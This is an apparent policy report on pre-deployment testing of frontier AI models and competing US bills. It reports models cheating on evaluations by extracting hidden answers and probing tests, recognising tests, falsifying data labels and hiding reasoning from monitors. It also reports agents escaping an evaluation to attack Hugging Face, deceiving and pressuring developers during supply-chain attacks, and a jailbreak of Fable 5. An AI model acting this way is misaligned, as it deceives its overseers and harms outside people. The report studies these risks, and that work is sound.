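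OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains something close to a precursor test, although OpenAI does not call it that. Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that can control this text may be able to hide its intentions there. OpenAI tests this control by telling models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, and measuring how often they succeed. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

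This is a useful early warning, and it came before anyone had shown that Astra hides its reasoning for its own purposes. But OpenAI had not set a level at which it would have to act. It says only that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. Pistillo's proposal would require that limit to be written down before the test.

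Many harmless models have some of the skills that a dangerous capability requires, so using these precursors as a trigger will produce false alarms. Listing the precursors also requires experts to foresee how models will reach the dangerous capability. In Zero Energy, the models devised new techniques as they went along, and a standards committee might well have left those off its list. Progress since 2025 has also made part of the proposal outdated. Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber-attacks, so precursors are now more useful for risks that are further off.

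### One model with three scores

A legal trigger also requires a measurement on which two competent testers would roughly agree. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It could not produce such a measurement because the model often cheated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the final tests.

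METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

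METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, the model would have been below it on the usual method and above it on either alternative. One can count cheating as failure because the model did not do the task, but a model that breaks into the scoring system has still shown a skill, and for some risks that skill is more worrying than the one being tested. Legislators who use such a score in a statute have to specify how to count cheating, because otherwise the developer will decide.

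METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator could accept that judgement as informed opinion, but not as the result of an independent test. METR warned against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve the published text and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to that review.

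In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested on its cyber evaluations cheated at least some of the time. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside a task's scope or takes a prohibited action, and it uses another language model to look for such behaviour in the records. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether this has happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A regulator therefore cannot treat a fall in observed misconduct as proof that models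 behave better.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It also made the model more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it believed it was in a test and more often if it did not. So part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

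The recognition rate was much higher a year later. Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At a high reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. These rates include only samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested. Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than its predecessor, so it could have recognized tests more often than the rates show.

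Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware that it was being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A regulator could conclude from this that Astra is able to behave well in the task, but could not assume that it would do so when it saw no sign of a test.

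### Novices in a biology laboratory

Test awareness matters less when researchers measure what people achieve with a model's help. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. It assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone, and asked them to do laboratory tasks that together represent making a virus from genetic material.

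Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

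This is strong evidence against the claim that models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not show that the models gave no help, because the interval includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. Neither a regulator who had to prove significant help nor a developer who had to rule it out, as under the companies' "cannot rule out" decisions, could do so with this evidence.

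The trial also took more than six months from the first experiments to publication, by which time developers had released stronger models. Such trials are too slow to require before every release. They could be more useful for checking whether a model's score on a cheap written test predicts what a novice can do in the laboratory.

### Simulated attacks on software suppliers

AISI based an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on supply-chain attacks that models had recently carried out in reality. In such an attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into software that others will install. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

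According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

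OpenAI's system card, published some weeks before AISI's report, gives a different count from AISI's tests. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly excluded it. The change in instructions reduced the rate by a factor of about thirty. If a law referred to "the rate of unauthorised attacks" without fixing the instructions, testers could change the result by choosing different instructions.

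The result also differs from OpenAI's findings. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within security boundaries better than its predecessor, and in OpenAI's trap tests Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. In AISI's test, Astra attacked more often than its predecessor. Both results can be true, because the tests involved different incentives and a more capable model is more likely to finish an attack it starts. But a regulator who saw only one result would rank the two models incorrectly for the other situation.

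AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope in earlier incidents, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is poor protection for people outside the test environment. A regulator could reasonably require monitoring and isolation on this evidence, but could not infer from it how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.

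### How much a clean result is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a regulator could weigh a negative result (one that finds no danger). Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

If releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and delaying a safe one does 1, then a model with probability p of being dangerous has an expected harm of 100p if released and 1 − p if delayed. Release is better only if 100p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/101, or about 1%.

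It is easiest to follow the rest by imagining 10,000 models.

| Stage | Dangerous models left | Safe models left | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| After one negative result | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| After two independent negative results | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% |

A model that passes one test still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, slightly above the cut-off, so one fairly good test is not enough to justify release. Passing a second, independent test lowers the chance to 0.3%, well below the cut-off. Requiring both tests delays 1,805 safe models instead of 950, but under the assumed losses the extra delay is worthwhile. The total loss is 3,805 units with two tests, compared with 10,950 with one test and 9,500 if no models are released.

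The result depends heavily on the starting assumption that 5% of models are dangerous, which no test supplies. If only 2% were dangerous, one negative result would be enough, because it would leave about a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous. If 20% were, even two negative results would not be enough, because they would leave a 1.2% chance. A developer and a regulator who start from different figures could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about release.

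The calculation also assumes that the second test has a fresh 80% chance of catching each dangerous model that the first one missed. But a model that passed the first test because it recognised it as a test will probably pass the second for the same reason. If all 100 missed models are like this, the second test catches none of them but still wrongly flags 855 safe models, leaving 100 dangerous models among the 7,795 that pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is then 1.3%, slightly higher than after one test.

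If only half of the missed models recognise tests, two negative results leave a chance of about 0.8%. The chance stays below the cut-off if fewer than roughly 70% of them do, but nobody can currently estimate that share for a real model. Adding more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the models that recognise tests would pass again.

A second piece of evidence is more useful if it could be wrong for different reasons from the first. OpenAI tried to get closer to such evidence by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and letting each model take the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model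 had expressed suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the comparison more credible, though it cannot rule out suspicion that a model did not write down.

### The rule of three

Many safety tests look for rare events and often find none. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For a failure rate p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n when n is large.

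GPT-6.2 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs of Apollo's research task in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700, so a million similar tasks could still contain up to 150 falsifications. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need 30,000 runs without a failure. That many runs would cost about $5 million at the median cost of Astra's attempts on Zero Energy.

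The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose AISI had run its supply-chain evaluation 100 times, using only the instructions that put the internet out of bounds. With a true rate of 0.4%, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attack, in which case it would have concluded that the rate was below 3%. That would have been correct for those instructions, but the rate was 12% with the vaguer instructions, and many users write vague instructions. OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card six days after publication, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

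### Harm during testing and internal use

OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke out and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

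A duty to test models before release would not have prevented this attack, and could make such attacks more common by increasing the number of tests. According to Axios, safeguards on American frontier models also hampered Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

In addition to monitoring Astra, OpenAI then encrypted stored versions of the model and required it to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely for coding. These conditions resemble a pre-deployment duty applied to internal deployment, except that OpenAI sets the pass mark and can change it.

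Government testers have had a similar accident. AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with several models and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers AISI had disabled. In the most serious case, AISI reports, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who noticed the code and rejected it.

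According to OpenAI, the instructions for this exercise named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI had no commercial reason to hurry, so competition between companies is not the only cause of these accidents. On 1 October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and of the work that remained.

More realistic tests are also more dangerous. At the rate AISI saw in its live exercise, the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a 1-in-10,000 failure would include about 2,500 in which an agent acted against someone outside the test. Testers can avoid this by simulating the internet, as AISI did for Astra, but a model may then detect the simulation and behave differently. A law that requires extensive testing therefore also needs security rules that apply from the first test run, long before the developer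 decides whether to release the model.

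## Federal action in the United States: an emergency order and competing bills

In June 2026, no federal law in the United States required developers to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it. The Commerce Department nevertheless took one such model off the market for more than two weeks, using export rules not written for AI. Several bills would now give the government a proper procedure for such decisions. They differ most on what should happen when the evidence is unclear or the government is late.

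### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

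The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Those partners would normally get the model before the public does, so officials could have more than 30 days before general release. But the order sets no minimum, so two days of access would satisfy it.

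The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) mentions reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him beforehand.

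The order creates no pre-deployment duty. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But that sentence limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. The Commerce Department claimed such a power ten days after the order.

The framework also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus unless the model was also good at hacking. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score low, but also for an honest developer to plan a release.

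### The letter that withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 is meant for general use and has strong safeguards against misuse for cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

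Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which lets the department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

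The regulation fits the letter poorly because it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas Anthropic needed a licence to serve even civilian users in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, but it accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

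Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since an American criminal could misuse a model with broken safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could. The letter restricted only foreigners, so it protected against American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American and foreign users apart.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic's customers receive any technology in this sense. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code.

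The department's export bureau had taken a similar view, advising in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on those opinions. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

The department could reply that users can extract technology through distillation, which means training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access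 to a model is probably not a controlled release just because users could distill it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The evidence and the end of the order

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

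Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later review of the Amazon report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little capability. Anthropic had a stake in the results because the product was its own, but government testers could check them.

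Anthropic also argued that the standard was impossible to meet. Before the launch, its own staff, government testers and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Every developer's models can be jailbroken in narrower ways. If one such jailbreak justified a recall, Anthropic said, the same standard would stop essentially all new releases.

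The company is right that the standard amounts to requiring no risk at all. But officials who hear that a very capable hacking model may be poorly guarded cannot be sure within a day whether the problem is narrow, so a short suspension while someone checks is defensible on precautionary grounds. Withholding the details is harder to defend, because a developer can't answer or fix a problem that nobody has properly described to it.

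The order ended in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

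By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of a jailbreak, which the two sides did not have in June. The score would depend on how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to find.

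Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing of models. On 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners known to the government.

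### The complaint about due process

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Bullock, who is outside the company, makes a similar argument. He describes the order as a de facto licensing regime that gave the affected company no due process, and thinks Congress should legislate even if the decision itself was justified.

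One could argue that the episode worked out reasonably well. The government suspended the model for 18 days, the company improved a safeguard, and customers got the model back. A statutory review would delay every covered model, including those that nobody is worried about.

This reply is partly persuasive, but the outcome depended on luck and on Anthropic's cooperation. Officials learned of the problem only because another company found it and somebody told them. Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove points out, so it had reasons to settle quickly whatever the merits. A company in a stronger position might have kept serving customers and challenged the letter in court, where the government's legal argument was weak.

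### Four designs for a federal duty

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, mandatory for developers whose systems cross a compute threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would make deployment conditional on compliance and would impose steep daily fines.

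Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, describes the requirement as "testing and approval before deployment". Approval would be a much stronger condition than compliance, because a model would stay off the market while the department had doubts about it. A developer that only has to join the programme and hand over the required information can release its model whatever the tests show.

The programme would also collect data on a wide range of harms, including attacks on infrastructure, loss of control, and the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It would study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would recommend measures, possibly including nationalisation. Testing a single model before release can show whether it writes working attack code, but not how it will affect the labour market.

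Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

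The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says the government should do the review because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. The bill builds on a policy framework the company published in June, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The framework covers only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by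 outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

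California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define the risks that a company's safety framework must address. Anthropic's draft uses them as the minimum for stopping a model, which is far more demanding. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also objects that developers could pay the evaluators. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had advocated since June.

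The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The proposal would require independent safety testing before AI systems "are used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous ones. The word "used" suggests that the duty would start with internal deployment, where the Hugging Face attack began. The institute's summary gives no pass mark or deadline.

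| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Gottheimer–Lawler | Anthropic's draft | AI Threat Prevention Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute threshold | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Size of developer and model for testing; imminent severe harm for a block | Use or deployment |
| Decision-maker | Energy Department | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Independent testers; summary names no final authority |
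| Burden of proof | On the developer, if release needs approval | Developer supplies access and data; NSA decides what to recommend | On the Commerce Department | Testing must come first; summary sets no standard |
| Deadline | None reported | 30 days, plus 30 | None before release; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | None in the summary |
| Default on silence | No release, if approval is required | Release | Release | Not stated in the summary |

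### An inconclusive biology result

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue has trained a model called Birch, which is large and capable enough to fall under all four proposals. Independent researchers ask 160 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks, 80 with Birch's help and 80 without. Twelve of those with Birch's help succeed, compared with eight of those without.

Birch therefore seems to multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 3.5. If everyone agrees that doubling the chance would be dangerous, the trial neither shows that Birch is dangerous nor rules it out. The company wants to release Birch as soon as it can after 1 March 2027.

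If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires approval, the Energy Department could hold Birch back until it had better evidence, which might take a very long time. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many volunteers, or 640. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, the new interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.3 and still include a doubling. But if the bill requires only participation, the company could release Birch as soon as it handed over the results.

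Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the company would give the NSA access on 1 March. The agency would have until 31 March to finish, or 30 April if it used the extension. It could not run a new laboratory trial in that time, so it would have to act on the evidence available. It might recommend that Birch refuse detailed questions about growing viruses unless the user is a vetted scientist. The company would generally have to add this safeguard before release, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did voluntarily when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. If the NSA had not finished by 30 April, the company could release Birch without the safeguard.

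Anthropic's draft would almost certainly let Birch go on sale. The outside evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department only of an imminent risk, and this result hardly shows one. If the department went to court anyway, it would need evidence that a biological attack with more than 50 casualties was a foreseeable, near-term risk. A trial of novices is unlikely to provide that evidence, and the company's lawyers would point out that this one is consistent with Birch giving no help at all.

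The AI Threat Prevention Act would require independent testing before anyone used Birch, and the trial could count towards that. An inconclusive result would stop the developer from going ahead if it had to show that Birch was safe, as under a strict version of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not if it only had to complete the tests. The ban would apply only if Birch counted as one of the most dangerous systems, and the trial gives little reason to think so.

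The Gottheimer–Lawler bill best addresses Birch's concern because it allows a limited safeguard when a result is uncertain. Its weak point is that, unlike the Cartagena Protocol, it treats silence as permission when the NSA is late, so the public's protection depends on how many reviewers the agency has.

If the NSA could review four models at a time and each review took 45 days, it could finish about 32 a year. If developers submitted 40, including substantial modifications, eight would be released without a completed review. An overworked agency might prevent this by sending every developer the same standard recommendations just before the deadline, which would comply with the law though the agency would have learned little about each model.

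Anthropic's draft is the best protection against another order like the one in June. Under it, a judge would have had to consider Amazon's report before Fable 5 went offline, and the department would probably have lost. But a rule that requires the government to prove imminent disaster gives it little power over a capability that is merely plausible, which is the situation the precautionary principle addresses. The draft's testing and reporting duties would still produce useful evidence, though the government could do little with most of it.

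### Other bills and proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Bullock had criticised their June discussion draft for not making clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. A power to suspend development resolves this only for the most extreme cases. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a general duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of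 care would suit harms that a court can examine afterwards, while the blocking power would need its own standard of evidence. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could define what counts as sufficient evidence, which these bills mostly do not, but its standards would bind developers only if a statute or contract required them to comply.

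Both the Senate draft and the Obernolte–Trahan draft in the House would override state laws. The House draft would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include evaluating a model and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds. It could therefore remove a state's pre-deployment duty even if the federal audits that replaced it proved weak. In return, it would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and broad powers to write rules for auditors.

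Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed by far the strictest bill. According to its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, however long that took. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that may already describe some models on the market. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies that break the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades. Penalties that severe would require a much more precise definition.

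### The administration's case against mandatory review

Trump opposes mandatory rules. The June executive order credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. Trump also regards the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected more cautiously that Congress cannot rush AI legislation.

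The argument about competition deserves a serious answer, because even a short review can cause a significant delay. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. A 60-day review starting with that announcement would have ended on 6 October, almost five weeks after the actual release. Defenders of American networks would have waited longer for a useful tool while foreign rivals continued their work. A developer could shorten the delay by giving the NSA access earlier, while still adding safeguards, but probably could not eliminate it.

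The claim that catastrophic risk is a hoax is much weaker, and the administration's conduct partly contradicts it. In the June letter, it treated one reported jailbreak as enough of a national security threat to restrict foreigners worldwide. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. Under that approach, as the Fable 5 episode shows, the government can act quickly, but companies do not know beforehand what will prompt it to act or how to satisfy it.

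The administration prefers what Trump calls "self-policing". In September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. AP notes that the accord left open later regulation. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, even companies that sincerely want to police themselves will find it increasingly difficult.

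### Prospects in the new Congress

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice of candidate.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders has said he will. Gottheimer has listed national security and critical infrastructure among the areas where Congress could act first, which suggests he will keep pressing for NSA review.

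The Democrats' majorities are large, but not large enough to override a veto. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting four Republican senators is realistic because several bills have bipartisan sponsors, but overriding a veto would require many Republicans to defy Trump.

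Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill had gone to two House committees, so a dispute over jurisdiction could easily delay it.

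States may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. More state laws would probably make the industry more interested in a single federal rule. Obernolte had already accepted federal audits and transparency duties in exchange for overriding state law, and a similar bargain may be the most plausible route to a statute that Trump would sign. The statute's value would depend on whether its duties were stronger than the state laws it replaced.

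## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a duty could be drafted

The table compares seven regimes on the seven points that a precautionary duty has to settle. The last row describes a bill before Congress.

| Regime | Trigger | Burden of proof | Standard of evidence | Safety margin | Default on silence | Review | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stocks (ICES advice) | Stock estimate below a set level | Poor data reduce the fleet's catch | 95% probability of being above the limit | Grows with measurement error | A new fishery may open before limits exist | Every year or two | Duty binds states; quotas can exceed the advice |
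| Dumping at sea (London Protocol) | Any dumping | Applicant | Levels for harmful substances, chosen by each state | Optional lower level | No dumping | Regular review of permits | Left to each state |
| Modified crops (Cartagena Protocol) | First import for release into the environment | Importing state, which may make the exporter do the assessment | Not defined | Not defined | No import, unless the state has waived written consent | On new evidence | None for a late decision |
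| Chemicals (REACH) | One tonne a year | Company to register, authority to restrict | Complete file | Outside the completeness check | Sale after three weeks | Checks on at least 20% of files | National penalties; companies rarely lose a registration |
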